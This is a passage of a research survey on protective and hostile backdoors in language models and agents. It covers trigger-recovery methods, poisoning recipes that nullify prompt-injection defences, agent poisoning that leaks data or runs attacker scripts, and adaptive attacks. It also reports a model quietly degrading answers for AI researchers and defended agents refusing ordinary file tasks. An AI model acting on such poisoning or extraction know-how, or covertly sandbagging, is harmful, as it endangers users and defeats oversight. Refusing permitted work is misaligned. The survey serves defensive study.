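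Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers what an insider could do with a secret password trained into a model. In one scenario, the password makes the model pursue a hidden goal. The insider puts it in a code base or system prompt, and copies of the model that read it pass it to other copies. In another, the password removes the model's safety limits, and the insider could use it to take over the models that monitor the system. The note is about AI systems much more capable than those of early 2026, and Forethought has not demonstrated either attack. But instruction keys could also spread between models. If many assistants share one key and read each other's messages, an instruction containing the key could tell each assistant to forward the whole instruction to the next.

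Forethought also proposes a protective trigger, or "master password". The company would train the model so that this password overrides any hidden one, then insert it during deployment. An insider could learn this password too, and the company would have to make sure that attackers couldn't train the model to ignore it.

### Recovering a trigger from the model

An attacker who has the model's weights may be able to find the trigger without a leak. Researchers have built several tools for finding unknown triggers, mainly so that auditors can detect malicious backdoors, but the same tools could help an attacker find the trigger for a protective backdoor.

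#### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings, then looks for recurring pieces of text. For the fixed-reply backdoors, an average of between 54% and 95% of these outputs contained the original trigger, depending on the model.

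The scanner then tests short strings x taken from the recurring text. It adds each one to a few ordinary prompts p and calculates

L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

A low score suggests a trigger. L_attn is low when the model pays little attention to x while reading the rest of the prompt, which suggests that it processes x separately. L_ent is low when x makes the model unusually certain of its next words. L_div is low when x makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

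The detection method flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code when triggered. For one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but still made the model write insecure code more often.

These results may overstate the danger to a protective trigger. The scanner works best when the backdoor always gives the same answer, but a safe mode or an instruction key produces many different answers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss fingerprinting triggers, which an owner plants to recognise copies of a model. Like protective triggers, these are secrets planted on purpose by the owner. Wang and colleagues' objective trains the model to produce only the answer, not the secret in front of it, so the model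 might memorise the secret less.

A test on a backdoor with a broader trigger gave a much weaker result. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and it would not have set the backdoor off. The test used a single sampling setting and did not run the full scanner, so it is evidence against the scanner's first step rather than a complete test. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* used the model's internal activity to search for triggers based on meaning, which succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

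#### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a way to identify part of a trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of a trusted reference model. Let ΔW be the difference in one weight matrix, and let x_l[k] represent token k as it reaches layer l of the network. The size of the effect on that token is

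σ_l(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_l[k]‖ over the matrices that read the token at that layer

Fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the training data, so a large value isn't suspicious in itself. Khilar therefore measures the same quantity for several clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and calculates

z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean models. The token with the highest z anywhere in the scanned layers is the method's answer.

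On 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the answer was always one of the trigger's own tokens. One of the models had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar had also trained the models on decoy phrases that shared part of the trigger but had no special effect. Training a model to ignore such phrases therefore doesn't necessarily hide the trigger from someone with the weights.

Khilar tested the method only on models with up to half a billion parameters. It gives only one token of the trigger, so an attacker would still have to work out the rest. It also needs the original base model and some clean fine-tunes of it, which an attacker might not have if the owner started from a private model.

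A trainer who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar froze the first 13 layers during training and then made unrelated changes to them, the method found none of 16 triggers. When those changes were random noise, all eight backdoors still worked perfectly. When Khilar instead added a penalty for leaving a visible trace, the method failed on both triggers tested, at every penalty strength, and the backdoor still worked perfectly.

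These failures are a problem for someone auditing a suspicious model, but the owner of a protective trigger can use them to keep the trigger secret. Still, in all eight models trained with the penalty, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the scanned places. An attacker willing to try about ten candidates instead of one would have found part of it.

Khilar also discusses whether a trigger can be kept secret from someone who has the model's weights. Cryptographers have proved that undetectable backdoors are possible in certain networks if whoever plants them can set the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that the result doesn't apply to backdoors installed with training examples, because a check simple enough for a model to learn is also simple enough to reconstruct from its weights. Protective triggers are normally installed with training examples, so if Kaneko is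 right, owners of open models shouldn't expect to keep their triggers secret indefinitely.

#### The ToxScreen benchmark

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen, which contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test trigger recovery on a larger scale. The searcher has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. A thief looking for a protective trigger would be in much the same position, since the defence's purpose would often be public and would reveal what behaviour to look for.

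Three methods that searched for the trigger using the model's gradients never found it. A simpler method tested about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, on roughly 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they produced the backdoor behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

Hughes and colleagues had put the planted trigger on the list, so this tested recognising it, not finding it from scratch. The difference is small for a single-token trigger, because a searcher can try the whole vocabulary, but very large for a long secret. The ranking was also uninformative on models that misbehaved too easily. On one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of the random tokens produced the target behaviour, and on another the real trigger ranked only 345th.

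An attacker doesn't need the real trigger if another string works as well. The gradient searches didn't recover the trigger, but they found other strings that got past the model's safety training. Hughes and colleagues count this as a failure because an auditor wants to know what someone planted. But if a search finds text that the model treats like a signed instruction, keeping the real key secret doesn't protect the owner.

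Most of these tools require access to the model's weights. The exception is ToxScreen's token ranking, which only requires sending prompts and reading the answers. But it tests 24,000 candidates with 150 prompts each, or about 3.6 million prompts per model, and can find only very short triggers. An agent that runs on a company's own servers is therefore better protected than one built on a model anybody can download. Attackers seem more likely to learn a hosted agent's trigger from exposed prompts or insiders than by using these tools.

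### Would changing the trigger help?

Replacing a trained trigger means training the model again. This can take only minutes, as it did for Li and colleagues, but disabling the old trigger may be harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, so a model could end up obeying both the new trigger and the stolen one. It would be safer to start from a copy that never learned the old trigger. If the owner used LoRA and kept the added weights separate, discarding them would leave such a copy.

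Changing the trigger regularly would help against former employees who know it and anyone who finds it in old logs. It would do little against someone who can make the model repeat its prompt, because they could get the new trigger the same way. The owner may also not know that a change is needed, since the theft of a trigger leaves few signs. Suo's idea of a separate signature for each user would limit the damage from one leak, but the model would have to learn many signatures and distinguish between them.

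FATH's tags change with every request, so an attacker can't reuse a tag stolen from an earlier one. A trained key can't change that often because the model has to learn each new one.

### Would it help to announce triggers openly?

Publishing a stop trigger lets defenders filter it out. The harness code that rescued the agent on Wikipedia worked because the string was public. If the string had leaked only to attackers, the twelve-hour search might have taken much longer. But publication also makes the trigger less useful to anyone who wants to stop an agent that would otherwise keep running. One commenter complained to Aphyr that somebody would now build a tool to remove the string. Aphyr replied that anyone who wanted it kept secret should ask Anthropic to take it out of the documentation.

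An owner can't usefully publish an instruction key, but can disclose that one exists and how it works. Khilar cites Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Forethought, by contrast, suggests that companies may need to keep some details of audits for hidden behaviour secret if attackers gain too much from practising against them.

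Anthropic faced a similar choice with safeguards that did not involve triggers. Its Claude Fable 5 model made some answers about developing advanced language models less effective without telling the user. After an outcry in June 2026, Anthropic made these safeguards visible and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for its original choice: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Hiding the safeguards had let it release the model sooner. An owner who keeps a protective backdoor secret may likewise be able to deploy it sooner, but with less reason to believe it would still work if someone else learned the trigger.

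For a stop trigger, the better solution may be to restrict which parts of the input can activate it. A commenter on Aphyr's post predicted that Anthropic would accept the string in the developer's own request but not in outside material the model reads. That would have let developers keep testing their software while preventing a stranger's email or a Wikipedia page from stopping the agent. StruQ's reserved markers work on the same principle.

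## Can an attacker's own backdoor defeat these defences?

An attacker's own backdoor can defeat these defences, at least in chat models. An attacker who can't learn the owner's trigger may be able to plant a different one by adding poisoned examples to the model's training data. The model can then obey injected instructions even after StruQ or SecAlign has trained it to ignore them. Attackers can poison agents in much the same way, although the studies of poisoned agents did not test those two defences.

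### A trigger for obeying injected text

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, fine-tuned three models on 100,000 instruction examples, of which they had poisoned 2%. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who built StruQ and SecAlign.) Each poisoned input had five parts, in this order:

s₁, t, s₂, t, s₁

Here s₁ is the original instruction, s₂ is a second, harmless instruction, and t is the trigger. The training answer responds only to s₂, so the model learns to drop the user's task and follow whatever instruction appears between two copies of the trigger. Repeating s₁ at the end teaches the model to ignore anything that follows the injected instruction. The repetition also helps the example get past filters that look for unlikely wording.

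Chen and colleagues then trained the models with StruQ or SecAlign on about 20,000 examples. In their phishing test, the injected instruction was to output a phishing address. The table gives attack success rates. The "ordinary" columns show the rate for the best of five handwritten attacks.

| Model | StruQ, ordinary | StruQ, backdoor | SecAlign, ordinary | SecAlign, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
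| Qwen2-7B | 25.2% | 100% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.0% | 96.4% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 39.4% | 100% | 0% | 98.2% |

The backdoor also worked for attacks other than phishing. When the injected instruction was a simple unrelated question, the models trained with SecAlign answered it 90–99% of the time. The best result for a defence was on Mistral, where SecAlign cut the success rate of an attack that inserted advertising to 50%. That attack always worked on the other two models.

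In the inbox example, the stranger would put the trigger before and after the sentence about forwarding the files. The backdoored models almost never answered the user's original question, though, so a user who asked for a summary would probably notice that it was missing. An attacker could presumably train a model to follow the injected instruction and also answer the user, but Chen and colleagues did not try this.

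In another of their tests, the system prompt contained a password and told the model not to reveal it, and the injected text asked for it. With the backdoor, the models revealed the password 74–89% of the time after StruQ training and 59–63% after SecAlign training. On Mistral the backdoor added little, because ordinary injections already got past SecAlign more than half the time. The owner's protective trigger is also a secret in the system prompt, so an attacker could use a backdoor to steal it.

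### Why did the defence training leave the backdoor in place?

The training objectives suggest an explanation, though Chen and colleagues didn't test one. StruQ and SecAlign train the model to ignore ordinary injected instructions, and none of their training inputs contains the attacker's trigger. A model that ignores ordinary injections but obeys triggered ones can therefore reach the same loss as one that ignores both. The safe mode for fine-tuning services relies on the same effect.

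In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in models that only continue a text. They planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, and the backdoors still worked after 20 more steps of training on ordinary text. When 1% of the examples in that extra training contained one of the triggers followed by normal text, that trigger stopped working. Removing a backdoor seems easy for a defender who knows the trigger, but training on clean data alone may have no effect.

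Defence training can still help if the model has learned the backdoor only weakly. On Qwen2-7B, poisoning 0.5% of the data (500 examples) worked about as well as poisoning 2%. With 0.1% (100 examples), the phishing attack succeeded about 70% of the time without a defence and about 7% after StruQ training.

The attacker needs to get a few hundred examples into the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attacker could publish a poisoned dataset that developers download, or work as a paid data labeller. Later, the attacker must put the trigger somewhere the model will read it. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights or the training code, or to know which defence the developer will use. The trigger still worked after the defences had added a separate section for data, even though the poisoned examples had no such section.

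Two filters that flag unlikely wording failed to identify the poisoned examples or the trigger. Chen and colleagues also replaced some of each model's weights with weights from the original pre-trained model, then fine-tuned it again on clean data. This stopped the phishing attack on Llama3-8B, but the advertising attack still succeeded 50–92% of the time across the three models.

### How attackers can poison agents

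Developers often train agents on records of completed tasks, which list what an agent observed and did at each step. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned such records so that a trigger made the agent leak user information to an outside server. They tested the agents on τ-Bench, which covers tool use in retail and airline tasks, and WebArena, which covers web browsing.

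On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of about 1%, and 100 gave 97%. On WebArena, 454 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data, gave an attack success rate of 99%. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones, so a developer who looked only at task success would see nothing wrong.

Boisvert and colleagues also fine-tuned poisoned models on clean data. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. These models began with very strong backdoors, since half of the τ-Bench training data and a quarter of the WebArena data had been malicious. Clean fine-tuning might work better on a more lightly poisoned model.

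The attacker doesn't need direct access to the training data. Many developers train a smaller model on records of a strong "teacher" agent working on websites or with tools. Boisvert and colleagues put injected instructions where the teacher would read them, and when the teacher obeyed, its mistake became a training example. After training, the rate at which the smaller model followed the same injection rose from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench and from 41% to 92% on WebArena.

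Screening the records helped, but not enough. The best of four guardrail models caught 69% of the poisoned WebArena examples without any false alarms, which would leave 372. In the earlier test, 225 had been enough to produce some successful attacks.

#### Long random triggers may be harder to plant in agents

One of these results also matters for protective triggers. With 5% of the WebArena data poisoned, a 100-token trigger made of ordinary text worked 98% of the time, while a random-looking trigger of the same length worked only 8% of the time. Raising the poisoned share to 25% increased the random-looking trigger's success rate to 59%, but the agent's task success rate fell from 21.6% to 11.4%.

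Wang and colleagues found the opposite in chat models, where 150 random tokens made a better safe-mode trigger than a readable prompt. The settings differ, because Boisvert and colleagues hid their trigger inside a long web page, while a safe-mode trigger comes at the start of the system prompt. Still, a long random secret may be harder to train into an agent than it was into Llama-2.

#### Poisoned pretraining data

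Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted the backdoor earlier, during pretraining. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each into a command-line agent. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally in a user's own request. The other was a rare string inside a block of text added to an unrelated task, as in a prompt injection. Each prompt was run 32 times, and the attack counted as successful if it worked at least once.

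| Model size | Trigger in the user's request | Trigger in injected text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of only about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%, and about one success in 290 attempts would produce the 10.5%. Even these rates are serious for an agent that thousands of people use, because one success lets the attacker run any code on the user's machine. The increase with model size is also worrying, although the largest model tested is tiny by current standards.

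The form of the poison made a large difference. In the results above, the poison was ordinary-looking documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated as fact that the trigger goes with the command. When the poison was instead sample conversations demonstrating the behaviour, the 92.7% figure fell to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the documents teach the model a belief, and that clean training teaches it how to use tools without correcting that belief. This is compatible with the explanation for SecAlign's failure, because in both cases the later training contains nothing that contradicts the backdoor.

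When the trigger is in the user's own request, StruQ's markers can't help, because there is no injected instruction for the model to ignore. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run and limiting what the agent may do. Such checks, like ROPE's check on where a recipient's address came from, don't depend on why the model produced a command.

Coding agents are an obvious target because they routinely run commands. Microsoft's security researchers warned about them in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned datasets and model checkpoints that can let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Even harmless later training can strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) showed that clean reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models called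 an attacker's server from at most 0.2% to 40–98% on inputs of the type used in training, because the server's correct answers earned a higher reward.

### Planting one trigger to remove another

A defender who knew the attacker's trigger could train the model to ignore it. Defensive Poisoning is meant to achieve the same result without knowing the trigger. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested it on chat models in two stages.

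The defender first adds four triggers of its own to the training data, which may already contain the attacker's trigger. Each appears in 1% of the examples, with a string of random words as the answer. Kim and Lee expect the model to process all the triggers, including the attacker's, partly through the same internal mechanisms. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the defensive triggers are present. If enough of the mechanisms are shared, the attacker's trigger should stop working too.

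The second stage uses 128 checked examples and minimises

CE(x, y) − λ log σ( π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d) )

Here x is a clean instruction, y is its correct answer, x_d is the same instruction with a defensive trigger, and y_d is the nonsense answer. CE is the usual training loss, which keeps the model good at ordinary instructions. The second term, weighted by λ = 0.1, rewards the model for making the correct answer more likely than the nonsense one when the trigger is present.

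Kim and Lee tested four kinds of hostile trigger, each with two behaviours (rude replies and needless refusals), on Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B. The defence cut attack success from 36–96% to less than 4% in every case. Fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples alone left attack success above 80% in six of the eight tests on Llama2-7B. However, Qwen3-8B answered 77–89% of ordinary instructions correctly after the defence, compared with 90% for a model trained only on clean data.

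There is some direct evidence that the triggers merge. After the first stage, the defensive triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the defender's. But the method is sensitive to the number of triggers. On Qwen3-1.7B, two or four defensive triggers cut the success rate of every rude-reply attack to below 2%, while with six the rates were 39–97%. Kim and Lee think that with too many triggers the model learns to treat any odd pattern as a cue for special behaviour. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't easily check whether they chose the right number.

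#### The same idea in agents

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a similar procedure on tool-calling agents. They planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B that made it take a harmful action, such as transferring money or deleting a file, and then added a second, known backdoor. In 115 experiments on AgentDyn, adding the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the rest, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action.

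They then trained the agent to behave normally when the second trigger was present. When they taught it to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When they taught it to point out the trigger and decline the harmful action, this happened in 14 of 18. An attacker who plants several backdoors at once is harder to stop, since the first step erased only about 36% of those. But removing a new defensive backdoor from such models also cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases.

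This is much closer to an email assistant's setting than the chat tests are, and the results are encouraging. However, they come from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and a defender can't tell whether an unknown backdoor is among the few that survive.

If the defender completes both stages, the planted trigger rarely works. Huang and colleagues found that the second backdoor's action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and occurred 1–2% of the time in the other three. Stopping after the first stage would be much worse, because the planted trigger would still work and the attacker's trigger might now cause the same action. Even after both stages, traces of the original trigger remained in the model's intermediate layers, so normal behaviour doesn't prove that the trigger has been fully removed.

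### Inoculation against an unknown trigger

Inoculation prompting works while the model is training on the poisoned data. It adds a temporary system prompt describing the unwanted behaviour to the training examples. *Inoculation Prompting* suggests that this prompt makes the bad examples less surprising, so training on them puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

One of its experiments tested this on a backdoor, using a training set of 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the user's message and 6,000 of secure code without it. Normally, a model trained on this data gives misaligned answers whenever the trigger appears. The developer added a prompt to the training examples that described the model as malicious only when the user's message contained an unusual token. Training with this prompt made the trigger much less effective when the model was later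 run without the prompt. The developer didn't need to know the trigger or which examples were poisoned, but the prompt had to mention that a trigger existed. Prompts that described only malice or unusual behaviour were far less effective.

The test measured misaligned answers in chat and did not include injected instructions. A developer might try a prompt saying that the model obeys text in its data when an unusual token surrounds it, but no one has shown that this would stop the attack on SecAlign.

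#### Access through the inoculation prompt

Dubiński and colleagues showed that prompts similar to the one used for inoculation can still bring back the unwanted behaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues trace this leakage to the usual practice of putting the same prompt on every example, which means the model never sees an example that shows where the unwanted behaviour should stop.

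Their solution is to find some examples that are clearly safe and pair them with varied prompts other than the inoculation prompt, including ones that contradict it. In five chat settings, this reduced leakage to about the level of a model trained only on safe data. Distinct safe examples amounting to 5% of the data were enough when repeated until they made up a quarter of the training set. Labelling bad examples as safe brought the leakage back, but labelling safe examples as bad did little harm.

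The exact inoculation prompt still brings out the unwanted behaviour, so Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two ways to limit access to it. Adding the prompt to some safe examples made it a less reliable trigger. They also added a password to the prompt on the bad examples and trained the model to behave safely when the password was wrong or missing. The correct password then brought out the behaviour much more often than any near-miss password they tested. A reserved token worked about as well as a rare word as the password, and the harness could remove that token from everything the model reads, as StruQ's front end does with its markers.

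In some settings, the password triggered part of the behaviour even without the inoculation prompt. The lock therefore depends heavily on that filter, which anyone running an open model can skip.

Single-token passwords also gave cleaner results than random multi-token strings. This suggests a trade-off for instruction keys, since a longer key is harder to guess but the model may learn its boundaries less precisely.

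### Would removing hostile backdoors also remove protective ones?

An attacker's own backdoor might defeat these defences. The methods above work because training a model to ignore one trigger can make it ignore others, and they don't distinguish hostile triggers from useful ones. Huang and colleagues also tested an agent with several backdoors. Directly removing one cut the others to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases.

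Bouger and colleagues studied when removal spreads in this way. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Removing one that made the model state a fixed name had almost no effect on the French one. For each removal, they measured how much every part of the network changed in response to a given trigger, and compared two removals by adding up the differences:

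CASD(i, j) = Σ |d_i − d_j|

Here d_i and d_j are the average changes in one component after removing backdoors i and j, and the sum runs over all components. Removing one backdoor disabled another when this distance was small, meaning that the two removals required similar changes. The rank correlation between the distance and the surviving attack success rate ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 across models.

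None of these studies included a protective backdoor, so the danger to one is an inference. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence were the hardest to remove by accident. A safe mode or an instruction key changes the model's behaviour more broadly, as the language-switching backdoors did, so it may be easier to remove. However, all eight triggers consisted of three uncommon words, and the model may have learned to ignore that pattern, so a trigger that looked different might survive.

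Anyone who wants both protections should clean the model first, then install the protective trigger, and test the trigger again after every later round of cleaning, because the owner would get no warning if cleaning removed it.

Skipping the cleaning is also risky. Adding a protective trigger to a model that already has a hostile one is much like the first stage of Defensive Poisoning, and Kim and Lee found that the two kinds of trigger can start to produce each other's behaviour. If that happened with a safe mode, the prefix on every request might bring out the attacker's behaviour with no attacker present. With an instruction key, the attacker's trigger might start to work as a key. Nobody seems to have tested either case, but an owner could check for both by comparing the model's behaviour before and after installing the defence.

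### Can an auditor tell the two apart?

A second objection is that accepting hidden behaviours makes hostile ones harder to spot. Detection is already difficult, as Microsoft points out. Today, an unexplained trigger is good evidence of tampering. If companies routinely planted secret triggers, auditors would have to work out who planted the one they found, and an insider could pass off a hostile trigger as a safety feature.

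Extra alarms would also make detectors less useful. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual activity linked to changes in a model's weights. It caught every malicious case but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena, so its warnings did little to distinguish malicious cases from harmless ones. A protective backdoor could set off such a detector often, particularly if its trigger were present on every request.

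Owners can argue that a trigger isn't hidden if they declare it to auditors. Tan and colleagues' documented control tokens follow this idea. The owner would give the auditor the trigger, a description of what it should do and the examples used to train it. The auditor could then measure the model's behaviour with and without the trigger, test inputs that nearly match it, and treat any undeclared trigger as hostile until someone explained it.

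This seems a good answer for public control tokens, but it is less convincing for secret ones, because every auditor who learns the secret could leak it. A declaration also doesn't prove that the trigger does only what the owner says. A model could refuse harmful requests when the declared trigger is present, as promised, but leak files when a second, undeclared word appears beside it. Finding that second word is as hard as finding any other hidden trigger.

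The auditor's job would be easier if the owner trained the protective trigger with LoRA and kept the added weights in a separate file. The auditor could then remove those weights and examine the original model by itself. Any trigger that still worked must have come from somewhere other than the protective training.

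## Does the protection hold against new attacks and in longer tasks?

Apparently no study among research preprints has trained a protective trigger into a model and then run the model as an agent on multi-step tasks with injected instructions, which is the setting that matters most for agents. Li and colleagues tested their trigger only in chat. The closest result comes from Chen and colleagues, who used DefensiveTokens to cut the average attack success rate on InjecAgent about fivefold, but that benchmark doesn't follow an agent through a whole task.

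The rest of the evidence comes from related defences, mainly StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign. These rely on a trained response to a marker, so their failures are a good guide to how a trigger could fail. Any conclusions drawn from them about protective backdoors are still inferences.

### Agents that fail at the first step

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, gave models trained with these three defences 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, with up to ten steps each. The tasks contained no real attacks, but they added attack-like phrases to tool results 30% of the time to see whether the words alone would disrupt the agent. At the first step, the model had seen only the system's instructions and the user's request, and no tool results.

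| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Refused | Malformed output | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
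| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The SecAlign models refused almost half the tasks before any threat could have appeared. One was asked to find a quarterly report in a folder and replied that it couldn't work with files, although it had a tool for listing them. The StruQ models mostly produced output that the harness couldn't parse as a tool call.

When an action fails, the harness lets the model try again. Li and Zhao argue that the model then repeats the same mistake until it runs out of steps. This explanation fits the SecAlign results better than the StruQ result on Llama, where the model got only 22.7% of first actions right but still completed 80.4% of the tasks. On Mistral, SecAlign completed one task out of 97 even though more than half of its first actions were valid, so something must also have gone wrong after the first action. The attack-like phrases in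 the tool results may have been part of the cause.

The paper's headline comparison also exaggerates how much the defence increases timeouts. It compares a 99% timeout rate for defended Mistral with 13% for undefended Llama, but undefended Mistral timed out on 49.5% of tasks. Completed tasks and timeouts add up to 100% for every model, so "completed" may only mean that the agent declared itself finished, whether or not it had done the task correctly.

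In Li and Zhao's tests, Meta-SecAlign did almost as well as the undefended Llama-3-8B. The comparison is inexact because Meta-SecAlign was built on a newer model, but it shows that defence training doesn't have to ruin an agent's performance. The effect seems to depend on the training recipe.

Li and Zhao also tested whether the models had learned to recognise threats or just suspicious words. They used 289 harmful prompts, many disguised by encoding or fictional framing, and 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation containing words such as "bypass". Undefended Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. With StruQ, it refused 37.4% of the harmful prompts and 70.5% of the harmless ones. With SecAlign, it refused 26.7% of the harmful prompts and 24.6% of the harmless ones.

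This does look like reliance on keywords, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Li and Zhao designed the set around cases where defended models do worse than undefended ones, so it can't be used to estimate typical rates. Many of the harmful prompts are also jailbreaks, which come from the user, and StruQ and SecAlign were not designed to stop those.

A protective safe mode could have the same faults. If the trigger appears only with refusals during training, the model may learn to refuse whenever the trigger is present, and the email assistant would then decline to open the inbox. Wang and colleagues saw only a small loss in summary quality with their safe mode, but their chat models had no tools, so they could not check whether the models would refuse to use them. The operator should be able to find this fault easily by running ordinary tasks with and without the trigger and comparing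 the agent's first actions.

### Training on an agent's own attempts

The source of the training answers may matter as much as the method. In 2026 an independent researcher trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist injected instructions using direct preference optimisation, which SecAlign also uses. The model counted as resisting if its next action wasn't the attacker's tool call. Training on canned answers raised resistance from 22.2% to 25.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Training on the model's own attempts at the tasks, with those in which it resisted as good examples and those in which it made the attacker's call as bad ones, raised resistance to 84.4%.

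The test used tools that hadn't appeared in training, so the model hadn't just memorised which tools to avoid. A second test used different kinds of attack as well as different tools, and resistance rose by 37.5 percentage points to 52.1%. The training therefore carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but much less well.

The researcher warned that a model can score well on this measure by doing nothing. The same training raised Mistral-Nemo's resistance by 82 points, but its tool calls on 89 prompts with no injection fell from 65 to one. Llama's improvement was genuine, because in the 90 attacked cases it called the right tool 73 times, refused three times and obeyed the attacker 14 times. A third model, Qwen, hardly improved.

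Protective backdoors have mostly relied on responses close to canned answers. Three of Li and colleagues' four triggers make the model produce a fixed phrase or opening, which is easy to teach and score. Their activation rates of nearly 100% may therefore be weak evidence that a trigger could control a long series of tool calls. An owner who wanted that kind of control would probably have to train the agent on its own attempts at real tasks, with the trigger present.

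*Weight-Level Defenses Improve LLM Agent Adversarial Robustness* (ICML 2026) describes ALICE, another defence that uses examples from agents. ALICE is a LoRA trained on pairs of agent records, one with an attack and one without. The training steers the model's internal activity back towards the user's task when an injection is present, rather than teaching the model to refuse. On AgentDojo, with Llama-3.3-70B and 13 kinds of attack, ALICE cut the average attack success rate from 14.04% to 0.31%, while utility under attack fell from 43.9% to 41.7%.

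ALICE has no trigger, but an owner could presumably train one to switch on the same behaviour, because the added weights already change what the model does in one situation but not another. Such a trigger would suit an email assistant much better than a trigger for refusals. But the 0.31% is an average over a fixed set of attacks, and other defences with similarly good results have failed badly against attackers who adapted to them.

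### Attackers who adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign about 2% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) raised the success rate to 96% with new attacks.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes injected texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best ones to propose more. Against Meta-SecAlign, a language model rewrote the most promising texts at each round. Against StruQ, they used reinforcement learning, which updated the attacking model's weights based on what worked. This attack succeeded in every case they tried.

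Many of the texts that beat the trained models imitated messages from the system rather than using strange strings. A different defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. One injection that beat it presented the malicious action as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the request doesn't prevent this, because the agent treats the malicious action as part of the user's task.

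Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people. In the scenarios used to compare them with the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. A low success rate for an automated attack is therefore only weak evidence that a defence works. This also applies to DefensiveTokens, which let through about half of GCG's attacks on average. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks like GCG unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly on text, so a better attacker might succeed much more often.

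#### Defences that keep a secret

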